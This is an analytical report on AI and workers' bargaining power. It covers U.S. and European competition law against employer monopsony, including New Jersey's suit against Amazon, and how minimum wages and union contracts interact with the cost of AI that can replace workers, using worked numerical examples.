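Inflation in the euro area was then about twice the ECB's target of 2 percent, which would normally lead workers to demand larger raises. Lane pointed out that hiring was low, which left workers less able to demand them. He added that AI had not yet changed labor market trends. The iTnews headline *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power* (2026) therefore states as fact what Lane mostly presented as a possibility.

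Low hiring and the threat of AI are hard to tell apart in wage data. In the earlier bargaining example, a worker brings in 60, could get 20 elsewhere and earns 40. If low hiring reduces what the worker could get elsewhere to 16, the wage falls to 38. If that alternative stays at 20 but the firm could earn 4 by using AI instead, the wage also falls to 38. To separate the two, researchers could check whether pay grows more slowly in occupations whose work AI can do than in others where hiring is equally weak. Pommer compared American occupations and found no such gap in wage growth, although the comparison was not designed to test bargaining power.

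Lane does not expect AI to lower pay in every case. In a July 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), he said that when technology lets the same workers produce more, their income rises by an amount that depends on their bargaining power and on institutions. Such technology could still reduce employment in particular occupations. EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026) describes an ECB scenario with higher output but fewer jobs in information technology.

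## Competition law cases and remedies for employers' power

American competition law can protect workers from powerful buyers of labor, much as it protects customers from powerful sellers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolization, which is gaining or keeping a dominant position improperly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. All three provisions cover buyers as well as sellers, although none uses the later word "monopsony," as the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains in *Antitrust and Worker Welfare* (2026).

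In the Sherman Act's first decades, the authorities used it against trade unions, because a union is an agreement among sellers of labor. Congress exempted unions in 1914, but cases on behalf of workers remained rare. Alexander and Salop (2023), in *Antitrust Worker Protections*, suggest that this was partly because people commonly assumed employers competed perfectly for staff.

### Agreements between employers

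The oldest important precedent is a 1926 case about sailors. Shipowners on the Pacific coast hired through joint associations, which set wages and made sailors register and wait their turn for a ship. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such an agreement could violate the Sherman Act.

Courts treat a plain agreement between employers to fix wages, or not to hire each other's staff (a "no-poach" agreement), as illegal in itself. A worker who sues over one doesn't have to show that the employers dominate a market or sell competing products. eBay and Intuit, for example, are in different businesses but both hire software engineers, and the government made them end a no-poach agreement. The Justice Department also brought a civil case challenging similar agreements among Apple, Google and several other technology companies.

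Criminal cases have gone less well for the government. It announced in 2016 that it would prosecute such agreements, but juries acquitted the defendants in two prominent cases in 2022. It finally won a conviction in 2025, for fixing the wages of home care nurses. Hovenkamp thinks part of the difficulty is that juries, and even some judges, see low wages as consistent with competition law's general aim of low prices.

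Some agreements are harder to judge because they are part of a legitimate joint business. McDonald's restaurants used to promise not to hire anyone who had worked for another McDonald's in the previous six months. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's USA, LLC* (2023), a federal appeals court let two workers continue their case against this no-poach clause. McDonald's ran some restaurants itself, so the agreement was partly between competitors. The court accepted that the clause could be lawful if it protected restaurants that had paid to train their staff, but asked why that purpose would require stopping a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring a worker from North Carolina.

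College athletes won a larger victory in 2021, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston*. The Court upheld an order that stopped the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) from limiting the education-related benefits colleges could offer players. But nobody in the case disputed that the NCAA had monopsony power and could push athletes' pay below the competitive level, so the decision gives little guidance to workers who must first prove that their employer has such power.

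European authorities have become more active too. In June 2025, the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, in its first decision against a no-poach agreement. The fine also covered sharing sensitive information and dividing up national markets, so it doesn't show how seriously the Commission took the no-poach agreement alone. The same month, the French competition authority fined engineering and IT companies a total of €29.5 million for no-poach agreements.

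### Mergers and noncompete agreements

A merger can be illegal because it harms sellers of labor, even if customers would pay no more. In 2022, a federal court blocked Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster for about $2.2 billion. The merged company would have bought almost half of the books that publishers expected to sell best. According to Legal Dive, the central question in the case was whether authors' advances were likely to fall.

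The court defined the market as publishing rights to "anticipated top-selling books", which the government identified by advances of at least $250,000. Authors Alliance's *Opinion Released in U.S. v. Bertelsmann* (2022) objects that such books make up only 2 percent of commercially published books, and that their authors do business very differently from other authors. But the narrow market had an economic basis, because publishers negotiate each advance separately and so could pay these authors less without changing anyone else's terms. If AI helps employers tailor pay to individual workers, it could make similarly narrow labor markets easier to prove.

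Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, the agencies are to examine competition for workers, and benefits to customers don't make up for a loss of competition among employers. The new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, though they do not bind the courts.

The law on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor after they leave, has been less stable. The FTC adopted a rule in 2024 that would have made nearly all of them unenforceable. A Texas court set the rule aside before it took effect, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025, choosing to challenge individual employers instead. In November 2026, Hovenkamp thought the rule was unlikely to return. He thinks it went too far but was probably closer to a competitive outcome than current law, under which workers usually have to prove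 that the employer has market power.

The earlier evidence from the United Arab Emirates suggests that η rises when workers can change employers more easily. A ban on noncompete agreements would probably have less effect where few workers have signed them or employers rarely enforce them.

### New Jersey's complaint against Amazon

On August 4, 2026, New Jersey filed what its attorney general's office calls the first case brought by a state against a company's monopsony conduct. It concerns the drivers who deliver Amazon's packages. Most of them work for small contractors, which Amazon calls Delivery Service Partners, rather than for Amazon.

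The complaint alleges that Amazon is the dominant buyer in two markets, one where it buys delivery services from the contractors and one where the contractors hire drivers. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), New Jersey alleges that Amazon makes it hard for contractors to serve other customers and tries to keep them small so that they have little bargaining power. It also allegedly stops them from competing for each other's drivers and works to prevent drivers from unionizing. New Jersey argues that this conduct violates sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act and state law.

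The complaint describes a high degree of control over drivers. Knapp (2026) reports in *New Jersey sues Amazon, alleging company suppresses delivery drivers' wages* that Amazon sets the routes and supplies the software, uniforms and vans. Amazon also allegedly watches drivers with AI and cameras inside the vans, and some drivers who supported a union were later fired or rejected by other contractors. The state wants the court to end these practices and award drivers three times the pay they lost.

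Amazon says the complaint is "not grounded in fact". It says that contractors make their own hiring decisions and can work for other customers, and that the contractors' employees are free to choose where they work.

In the earlier data-labeling example, a developer also bought labor through a contractor, paying the contractor $25 an hour while the worker received $15. If contractors competed fully for workers, the wage could rise to $25, but no higher unless the developer paid contractors more. Similarly, ending the alleged limits on hiring would let drivers in New Jersey move between contractors, but how much their pay rose would depend on what Amazon paid for deliveries. New Jersey argues that this competition would put pressure on Amazon to pay contractors more.

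The claims about unions are more unusual, because workers normally take such complaints to the National Labor Relations Board, which has to work through an administrative process before a case reaches a federal court. Swerdlow argues in *When Monopolists Union-Bust* that the Sherman Act could supplement this process because it lets private plaintiffs go straight to court. A plaintiff would have to show that blocking a union harmed competition as well as the workers involved.

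In the latest reported step, the attorney general asked the court for permission to seek evidence from Amazon on a faster schedule, citing an "immediate need", according to Law360's *NJ AG Seeks Expedited Discovery In Amazon Antitrust Suit*. No ruling has been reported on the market definition or on whether Amazon broke the law.

New Jersey has also joined the FTC's separate case accusing Amazon of monopoly power over online sales. Trial is due in 2027, though Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over the date. Amazon faces claims about both kinds of power at once, but in different courts, and neither case addresses how the two combine.

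### The dispute over who competes for drivers

Trevor Wagener is chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon. In *New Jersey's Monopsony Case Against Amazon Relies on an Indefensible Market Definition* (2026), he argues that the state has defined the drivers' labor market by whose packages they carry, when it should have asked where else they could work. Most of the driving jobs require only an ordinary driver's license, so drivers could apply to other delivery companies or take quite different jobs.

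The appeals court in the McDonald's case refused to accept a similarly narrow market, made up only of the chain's workers, because they could work at Wendy's the following week. One of the two workers who sued had at least 42 other quick-service restaurants within three miles of her home. That court's decisions don't bind the court in New Jersey, but Amazon can cite the reasoning. The workers could continue their case only because a plain agreement between competitors is illegal whatever the market is. New Jersey could make the same argument about the alleged limits on hiring, but it would need to show an agreement between competing employers, not just separate agreements between Amazon and each contractor.

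According to the complaint, drivers for UPS, FedEx and the Postal Service earn significantly more. New Jersey nevertheless leaves these employers out of its definition of the market, arguing that a driver "cannot simply decide to work for an alternative employer" because that employer must have a vacancy and choose to hire the driver. Wagener answers that this is true of almost every job.

Two employers can be in the same labor market even if workers must wait for a vacancy at one of them, but an employer that seldom hires does little to keep pay up at other employers. The Shift Project's *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, a report by Harvard researchers, finds that drivers for Amazon earn $19 an hour on average and unionized drivers at UPS earn $35. If drivers could move to UPS whenever they liked, few would stay for $19. The gap suggests that UPS has many more willing applicants than openings,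 although some of the gap reflects experience, since pay at UPS rises sharply with seniority.

The gap doesn't measure Amazon's markdown either, because a union can win pay above the competitive level, and a driver may bring in more revenue at one company than at the other. To estimate the markdown, New Jersey would need to know how many drivers leave when their pay falls, or how much revenue each driver adds.

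Most estimates of η for other employers lie between 1 and 4, including many for people without specialized skills, so an employer may have monopsony power over these drivers even though they need only an ordinary license. But the earlier study of a warehouse company, whose workers are more like these drivers than nurses or teachers are, implied an η of about 17, which would mean much less monopsony power.

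### Testing a labor market with a 5 percent pay cut

Wagener argues that New Jersey should have used a standard test, the hypothetical monopsonist test. Under this test, the jobs in a proposed market form a market if a single company that controlled all of them could profitably cut pay by a small but lasting amount, usually 5 percent. If too many workers would leave for the cut to be profitable, the proposed market is too narrow, so the economist adds the jobs they would leave for and repeats the test. The Justice Department used this test in the publishing case.

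Suppose the company has 100 workers who each bring in 60 and earn 40, which is two-thirds of their marginal revenue product. It keeps 20 per worker, or 2,000 in all. A 5 percent pay cut lowers the wage to 38 and raises what it keeps per worker to 22. If η for these jobs as a group is 2, the company loses 10 percent of its workers. It then keeps 22 for each of the remaining 90, or 1,980 in all, so the cut lowers its profit.

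The cut would have broken even if the company had lost 9.1 percent of its workers. In general,

break-even loss = 0.05 × w / (MRPL − w + 0.05 × w).

The actual loss of 10 percent is larger, so the test implies that these jobs are not a market and that no single employer could have much power over them, even though the workers are already paid a third less than they bring in.

The test fails because the employer has already cut pay as far as it wants to. With an η of 2, the profit-maximizing wage is 40, so any further cut lowers profit, and a test that starts from that wage will find the market too narrow. Economists call the same error in product markets the cellophane fallacy. In 1956, the Supreme Court found that the chemical company DuPont had no monopoly over cellophane because buyers would switch to other wrapping materials if its price rose. But buyers might have been willing to switch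 only because DuPont was already charging a monopoly price.

The starting wage has a large effect on the result:

| Wage as a share of the marginal revenue product | Break-even loss of workers | Highest η at which a 5% pay cut is profitable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0% | 6.2 |
| 80% | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| 67% | 9.1% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.95 |

(The last column assumes that the company loses 5 × η percent of its workers.)

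Starting from the competitive wage creates the opposite problem, because almost any group of jobs would then count as a market. A company that pays workers everything they bring in makes no profit on them, so a wage cut is profitable as long as anyone stays. Even with an η of 15, a quarter of the workers would remain after a 5 percent cut.

The test works better for mergers, where the question is whether competition will weaken from its present level, so the current wage is a sensible starting point. New Jersey alleges that Amazon has already depressed drivers' pay. If it is right, a test that starts from their current wages would wrongly favor Amazon. The court would learn more from direct evidence, such as how many drivers left when pay rose more slowly at some contractors than at others, than from the test.

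### Whether lower prices can excuse lower wages

A company might admit that it pays workers less and argue that its customers benefit. Competition lawyers disagree about whether a court should listen.

Alexander and Salop think benefits in one market should not justify a loss of competition in another, a principle they take from a 1963 Supreme Court decision on a bank merger. They would apply it to every restraint on competition for workers, and equally to agreements that raise workers' pay at customers' expense. If courts weigh benefits against harm anyway, Alexander and Salop would require the company to prove that the benefits clearly outweigh the harm.

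Hovenkamp agrees about plain wage fixing. Companies can't excuse an agreement to raise prices by saying it lets them pay higher wages, and he sees no reason to let them excuse an agreement to hold down wages by saying it lets them lower prices. But he warns against ignoring product markets when a merger or joint venture makes companies more productive. If it raises output by 10 percent, it should increase jobs by roughly 10 percent, so a rule that blocks it would hurt workers too. Hovenkamp (2023) criticizes the political right and left for supporting policies that reduce output and therefore harm labor.

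The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center skeptical of broad antitrust enforcement, argues that authorities must consider how much of a fall in labor costs reaches customers, because every supply chain ends with consumers. It also points out that a merger's savings can be hard to tell apart from its power over suppliers, since both appear as lower costs.

An employer that lowers its posted wage by hiring fewer people also produces less, which can raise prices, so there is often no benefit to customers to weigh against the harm to workers. Alexander and Salop note that customers are more likely to gain when an employer uses bargaining power to lower pay without cutting its workforce.

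AI can also create cases in which employers' power harms workers without affecting customers. When AI costs 50 and sellers compete, the price is 50 whether or not employers compete for workers. Employers with power over the wage lower pay from 50 to 35, but customers can still buy as much because AI makes the units that people no longer make. Workers' rents fall from 450 to 112.5, but a court that looked only at prices would find no harm.

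A real conflict arises when a merger lowers both wages and costs. Suppose competing employers whose AI costs 50 merge. The merger lowers the cost of AI to 45, and competition from sellers elsewhere lowers the price by the same amount, from 50 to 45. The wage falls from 50 to 32.5. Customers gain 262.5, the merged firm gains 156 and workers lose 372, so the total gain is 47. A court that adds up all the effects would approve the merger, and one that follows Alexander and Salop would block it. It would also matter whether the employers could get the cheaper AI without merging, because then the wage would be 45 and the total gain would be 125.

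Hovenkamp's argument about jobs is weaker for firms that use AI to produce additional output. The argument depends on higher output requiring more workers, but these firms can increase output by 10 percent without hiring anyone.

The Supreme Court has not clearly settled whether benefits to consumers can justify harm to workers. The judges in the McDonald's case took the college athletes' decision to mean that they can't. But the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, complained in *Supreme Court Punts On Real Change for NCAA Players With Narrow Decision* that the Court had implicitly accepted the lower courts' practice of weighing the two.

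### AI companies that hire a rival's staff without buying the company

Some AI companies have taken over much of a rival without a conventional merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and paid the company to license its models. In July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its engineers. Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a license to Windsurf's technology.

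American merger law does not clearly cover such deals, because section 7 applies to purchases of shares or assets. Employees are neither, and a buyer can argue that a nonexclusive license leaves the seller free to stay in business. The British competition authority, by contrast, decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the team, together with its other arrangements with Inflection, amounted to a merger that it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

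These deals can be good for the workers who move, and they are the kind of competition for staff that no-poach agreements suppress. But if the company that loses its leading people stops developing AI, customers have fewer suppliers and engineers have one fewer employer to choose from. A regulator could examine the license and the hiring as one transaction, as Britain's did, without stopping individual engineers from changing jobs.

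These deals affect call handlers and other workers whom AI might replace mainly by changing the price of AI. In the earlier example with competing buyers, a developer without rivals raises that price from 50 to 55, and the wage rises with it. Blocking a deal that would remove the developer's last rival would therefore help customers but could keep these workers' pay lower.

### What competition law cannot reach

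Replacing workers with AI does not in itself violate competition law, and neither does paying a low wage, even if the firm has considerable monopsony power. A violation requires an agreement, a merger or conduct that improperly protects or extends the firm's power. The firm in the worked example does none of these things when it adopts AI, cuts staff and lowers pay.

This leaves out much of what economists count as employers' power. If workers stay because they like the hours or live nearby, η can be low even though no one has done anything wrong. Rogers, a labor law scholar, doubts that tougher enforcement would help workers much, because employers also get power from the basic rules of labor, employment and company law.

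The same requirement applies when many firms automate at once. If each insurer independently decides to replace its call handlers, the loss of alternative jobs can lower η for the workers who remain, but there is no agreement to challenge. An agreement among insurers to automate less could itself be illegal, because competitors would be deciding together how to run their businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers such agreements as a way to protect spending, but firms would probably need the government's permission to make one.

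Courts have applied section 1 of the Sherman Act to employers that exchange salary information to hold down wages. Rival employers that share confidential pay data through the same AI pay-setting system could face a similar claim. But section 1 would not apply to an employer that uses only its own records to predict which workers would accept lower pay, because that employer makes no agreement with anyone.

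### What more competition would do when AI costs 50

If the authorities find a violation and manage to restore competition, the effect on workers depends on which market they fix. The table starts from the firm with both kinds of power and an AI that costs 50, and shows the effects of full competition in either market or both.

| Competition restored | Workers | Wage | Price | Workers' rents | Customers' gains | Profit | Total gains |
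|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 35 | 75 | 112.5 | 312.5 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Among sellers only | 15 | 35 | 50 | 112.5 | 1,250 | 225 | 1,587.5 |
| Among employers only | 26.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 356 | 356 | 711 | 1,422 |
| In both markets | 30 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,700 |

Competition among sellers lowers the price from 75 to 50 and doubles output, but none of the extra work goes to people. A 16th worker would cost the firm 51, including raises for the other 15, while the AI makes the same unit for 50. The price doesn't affect this comparison, so the firm keeps 15 workers at a wage of 35.

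Before AI, the same remedy would have helped workers. The firm could increase output only by hiring, so competition among sellers would have raised the wage from 40 to 46.7 and employment from 20 to 26.7. Once AI is the cheapest way to make another unit, workers benefit from lower prices only as customers. The FTC's case about Amazon's sales could therefore raise warehouse pay less in the future than it would have before Amazon could automate the work.

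Competition among employers has nearly the opposite effect. The firm no longer counts raises for its other workers as a cost of hiring, so a worker costs it 46.7, compared with 50 for AI, and it stops using AI. Pay rises by a third. Customers gain little because the firm still limits output to keep its price high.

Once employers compete for workers, adding competition among sellers also helps workers. Output nearly doubles, and employers hire people until the wage reaches 50, then use AI to produce the rest. A remedy in the product market therefore raises the wage by 3.3 when it follows a remedy in the labor market, although it does not raise the wage by itself.

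Real remedies would fall short of full competition. In the simple model described earlier, an employer with a quarter of the jobs in its market has an η of 2. Splitting it into two equal companies would raise η to 4. If AI still set the workers' marginal revenue product at 50, the wage would rise from 33 to 40. The increase would be smaller if the employer's power came mostly from workers' tastes for particular jobs, because a breakup would not change those tastes.

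Competition also can't raise the wage above the cost of AI, since any employer would then use the AI instead. If AI cost 30 instead of 50, the firm with both powers would pay 25, and full competition would raise the wage only to 30, half of the competitive wage before AI. Enforcers usually ask whether pay is below the competitive level, so by their standard a wage of 30 would show that the remedy had succeeded. Hafiz (2025) criticizes this standard more generally in *Toward a Progressive Labor Antitrust*, arguing that Congress rejected competitively set wages in favor of bargained ones when it passed laws protecting unions.

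## Minimum wages and collective bargaining when AI can do the work

Governments can also raise pay without making employers compete for workers, by setting a minimum wage or helping workers bargain through unions. When an employer has monopsony power, either approach can both raise pay and create jobs. But both approaches depend on the employer needing workers, and AI reduces that need.

### How a minimum wage can create jobs

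Before AI, the firm in the worked example stops at 20 workers and a wage of 40, because hiring a 21st would mean raising everyone's pay. With a minimum wage of 45, the firm has to pay everyone 45 anyway, so each additional worker costs only 45 until it has hired all 25 people who will work for that wage. The last of them adds about 50 to revenue, so the firm hires all 25, and the price of its product falls from 80 to 75.

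Employment peaks at 26.7 when the minimum is 46.7, the wage this firm would pay if employers competed for workers. Above that, more people want jobs than the firm wants to hire. A minimum of 55 still gives 22.5 jobs, more than without a minimum. Employment falls below its no-minimum level only when the minimum is above 60.

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) use employers' power to explain why many studies find that large minimum wage increases have no significant effect on employment. Other economists dispute such findings. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* describes an argument over research by Arindrajit Dube, who compared the jobs that disappear up to $4 below a new minimum with those that appear up to $5 above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez accept the case for updated methods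 but object to choices such as this range, which can change the result.

### The cost of AI as a ceiling

Once the firm can use AI that costs 50, a minimum wage has different effects:

| Minimum wage | Workers without AI | Workers with AI at 50 | Wage with AI | Units made by AI | Price with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 35 | 10 | 75 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 75 |
| 45 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 0 | 75 |
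| 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 0 | 73.3 |
| 55 | 22.5 | 0 | – | 25 | 75 |

A minimum wage of 45 raises pay from 35 to 45 and employment from 15 to 25, and the firm stops using AI. Customers pay the same price. Workers' rents rise by 200 and profit falls by 100. The net gain is 100 because people who would work for between 35 and 45 now do work that AI did for 50.

A minimum wage of 55 ends employment, although without AI it would have raised employment from 20 to 22.5. Workers lose rents of 112.5, the firm's profit falls from 850 to 625 because it can no longer hire people for less than AI costs, and consumers don't benefit because the price stays at 75.

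A minimum wage is therefore useful only up to the cost of AI, and that limit falls as AI gets cheaper. The minimum delays job losses but makes them sudden. Suppose the government sets it at 45 when AI costs 50, and the cost of AI then drops to 44. Employment falls from 25 people to zero, whereas without a minimum the firm would have kept 12 people at a wage of 32.

If the full cost of the firm's AI fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score recently has, it would drop from 50 to 45 in about two weeks. The full cost probably falls much more slowly, because the firm also pays for software, supervision and correcting mistakes. But a legislature that revises the minimum wage every few years could still fall behind.

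Lowering the minimum wage to just below the cost of AI would save some jobs. If AI costs 30, the firm would employ five people at a wage of 25 with no minimum, and ten people with a minimum just under 30. But those ten would earn less than the 40 the firm paid before AI.

AI is much cheaper than people for some work and can't do other work at all. The same minimum wage could create jobs in nursing homes and end them in call centers, which is an argument for setting different minimums in different industries.

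### Minimum wages and robots in American factories

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, tested whether higher minimum wages lead manufacturers to adopt robots. They linked American census records for 1992–2021 with customs data, which show when a plant began importing robots. The sample covers about 240,000 single-plant firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*.

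States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so the researchers compared firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Where the minimum wage was 10 percent higher, firms were about 8 percent more likely to adopt robots. This increase is relative to the average adoption rate, so if 1 percent of firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 1.08 percent would do so with the higher minimum.

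Studies in other countries have similar findings, with exceptions. When Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 percent in 2016, medium-sized and large firms bought more robots, but the effect across all firms was not significant. In Germany, which introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many people doing simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond by adopting robots.

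In the worked example, a minimum wage of 45 makes the firm use less AI. At American plants, the study found that higher minimum wages increased robot adoption on average, which would not have happened if most plants had been in the same position as that firm. This suggests that at some plants, the minimum wage made people more expensive than robots for certain tasks. Other plants may still have kept people they would otherwise have replaced.

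The study does not measure what happened to employment afterward. If 1 percent of plants adopt robots and each then cuts a fifth of its jobs, the 10 percent higher minimum wage would eliminate 16 of every 100,000 jobs through additional robot adoption. The loss would be several times larger if mostly large plants adopted robots. It could become a gain if adopters won customers and grew, as Dutch adopters did while their rivals shrank. Robert Seamans, who co-wrote the study, said in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful" and that it highlights the need for retraining and similar help.

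Wage increases could lead more employers to switch to AI than to robots. AI usually costs less to set up, so a smaller increase might be enough to make an employer switch.

### Why a union might negotiate about technology

When one employer faces one union, both have market power, and economists call this a bilateral monopoly. In the worked example before AI, the firm would choose a wage of 40 and employ 20 people. If the union could set any wage and wanted to maximize workers' total rents, it would choose 68, and the firm would employ 16. (This assumes that the jobs go to the people with the worst alternatives.) The actual wage would fall between 40 and 68, depending on each side's bargaining strength. A union wage between 40 and 60 would also raise employment above 20, as a minimum wage can.

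A union that negotiates only wages faces the same ceiling as a minimum wage. If AI can do the work for 50 and the firm is free to use it, a union that insists on a wage of 55 will leave its members without jobs.

A contract that also covers technology can get around this ceiling for a time. In the earlier bargaining example, where a worker brings in 60 and could get 20 elsewhere, AI that costs 50 lowers the wage from 40 to 35. But if the union has already signed a contract that bars the firm from using AI for this work, the firm has no better alternative than before, and the wage stays at 40 until the contract expires.

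Such a clause costs the firm little while AI is still too expensive to use, but the union will find it harder to renew once AI is cheaper. If AI costs 30 at renewal, the wage without the clause would be 25, so keeping the clause would cost the firm 15 per worker. The union would have to offer something in return or threaten a strike.

The clause can also give workers a share of the savings from AI. If the cost of AI falls to 10 while the contract is still in force, the firm could earn 50 from AI instead of the 20 it earns from each worker, a gain of 30. The worker would lose 20 by leaving, so any payment between 20 and 30 for giving up the job would leave both sides better off. Unions have traditionally bargained only about the effects of a decision the firm has already made. A union limited in this way can also ask for severance pay, but the firm doesn't need its consent to replace the workers.

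### What unions have won since 2023

Film and television writers won some of the best-known rules on AI after their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike in 2023. According to Bivens and Zipperer, the rules let writers use AI as a tool but bar studios from using it to undermine writers' claims to credit. Credit helps determine residuals, the payments writers receive when their work is shown again.

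The writers' next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps those rules. According to a WGA summary, studios must also tell the union if they license writers' work to train commercial generative AI, and the union can ask to discuss the terms, including payment. But Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) points out that the studios did not agree to pay and may still license the work. The WGA says the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs. The 2023 rules evidently did not prevent that, though the contraction may have had little to do with AI.

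A dispute at the news outlet Politico is clearer evidence that an agreement can change what an employer does. Politico's union contract required it to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools so the union could bargain over them, and to have people oversee the tools' work. In 2024, Politico launched AI summaries of live political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. An arbitrator found that Politico had violated the contract by introducing them without notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico later agreed to shut down both tools, according to a copy of a union announcement, *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools at center of landmark arbitration*.

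The ruling came in November 2025, 15 months after the union filed its first complaints, and AI can improve a great deal in that time. The case protected about 260 journalists' say over AI, but it doesn't show whether they would otherwise have lost pay or jobs.

The NewsGuild, the journalists' union, had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions by July 2026, its president told Axios (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). But nearly 90 percent of American workers have no union to negotiate for them.

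Having a union does not guarantee workers a say over technology either. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one provision on software that monitors or manages workers, most commonly a requirement that employers notify workers about it. Almost half did not know whether their contract had any such provision, and most said they lacked meaningful input into how their employer used technology.

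These provisions concern monitoring and management, not replacing workers. They could affect pay, since closer monitoring can reduce the premium an employer pays to discourage slacking. But the survey did not measure that effect, and workers who feel better informed do not necessarily earn more. Researchers would need to compare similar workplaces with and without AI clauses to find out how the clauses affect pay and employment.

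### The case for worker power as AI policy

Bivens and Zipperer, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, argue that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. In their view, American pay has grown slowly because unions declined, the federal minimum wage lost value and governments tolerated high unemployment. They note that the spread of the internet in the late 1990s coincided with faster productivity growth, low unemployment and healthy wage growth.

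Bivens and Zipperer use the example of recording devices in trucks to show that the effect of a technology depends on who controls it. Trucking companies first installed the devices to check that drivers got enough rest, and now use them to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. The same records could prove that a driver spent hours waiting at a port and should be paid for it. Bivens and Zipperer think a strong union could have insisted that the records be used this way.

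They therefore have little confidence in national rules written specifically for AI at work. They prefer to make it easier to organize unions, improve social insurance and keep unemployment low. These measures would help whether or not AI replaces many people, because workers with savings, benefits or other job offers can refuse low pay.

The Economic Policy Institute has since applied the argument to AI in more detail. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which it published in November 2026, recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions.

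The Roosevelt Institute, another think tank that supports stronger unions, wants bargaining to cover whole industries. An insurer that agreed to limit its use of AI would then not lose customers to rivals without such limits. Federal labor law largely prevents states from setting up such bargaining for private companies. The institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* asks Congress to lift this restriction for bargaining over AI and related technologies.

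States can already use standards boards, on which workers, employers and government representatives set conditions for an industry. OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* gives California's Fast Food Council as an example. A board could set a higher minimum wage in industries where AI is expensive than in those where it is cheap, but it would need to know what AI costs each industry.

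Employers object that such arrangements suppress competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, calls them "cartel bargaining" in the title of its white paper, *Cartel Bargaining, Ballot Initiatives, and “Industrial Democracy”*. The worked example supports this objection if the union is strong enough to win its preferred wage of 68, because the price then rises from 80 to 84 and four people lose their jobs. But at a wage of 45, the union only offsets the employer's power, and workers and customers both gain.

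An industry-wide agreement also can't stop customers from buying from companies it doesn't cover, which might include foreign call centers or AI developers that sell a finished service.

### When a strike no longer stops production

The main objection to relying on worker power is that a strike threatens little if AI can carry on the work. In the worked example before AI, a strike stops production and costs the firm its whole profit. Once the firm has AI that can take over the strikers' work immediately, it loses much less:

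| Cost of AI | Workers | Normal profit | Profit during a strike | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 15 | 850 | 625 | 26% |
| 40 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 30 | 5 | 1,250 | 1,225 | 2% |

With AI at 30, the firm could hold out almost indefinitely. A strike would not hurt the developer that sells the AI either, and might increase its sales.

Supporters of worker power accept part of this. Roosevelt Forward's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* concedes that where a technology eliminates many jobs, worker power might reduce the harm but can't prevent it entirely. Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge that AI could be the technology that finally harms most workers, although they saw no evidence of this in 2024. Their historical evidence comes from technologies that still needed people to do most of the work, so it is a much weaker guide to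 the effects of AI that can do nearly all of it.

Workers keep their leverage if the firm can't operate without them. Suppose AI at 30 does most of the work, but the five remaining workers approve payments that legally require a person's approval. If they strike, the firm loses its entire profit of 1,250, or 250 per striker. Before AI, a strike cost the firm only 40 per striker. Automation can therefore strengthen the position of the few workers it can't replace, if the firm can't easily hire others for the same job.

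This leverage lasts only as long as its source. A skill shortage ends when enough people have trained or AI has learned the skill, and high pay encourages both. A legal requirement for human approval can outlast improvements in AI, but businesses can lobby to change it. Physical work may take longer to automate than office work. Electricians who wire data centers, for example, currently benefit from the growth of AI. Such differences make it harder for unions to act together. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry.

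Workers whom AI will soon be able to replace have the most to gain from bargaining early, because a long contract preserves terms they might not be able to win later. The Hollywood writers will keep their current protections until May 2030, even if AI becomes able to write scripts that studios would be glad to film. When the writers negotiate again, the studios will be able to compare them with the AI available then.

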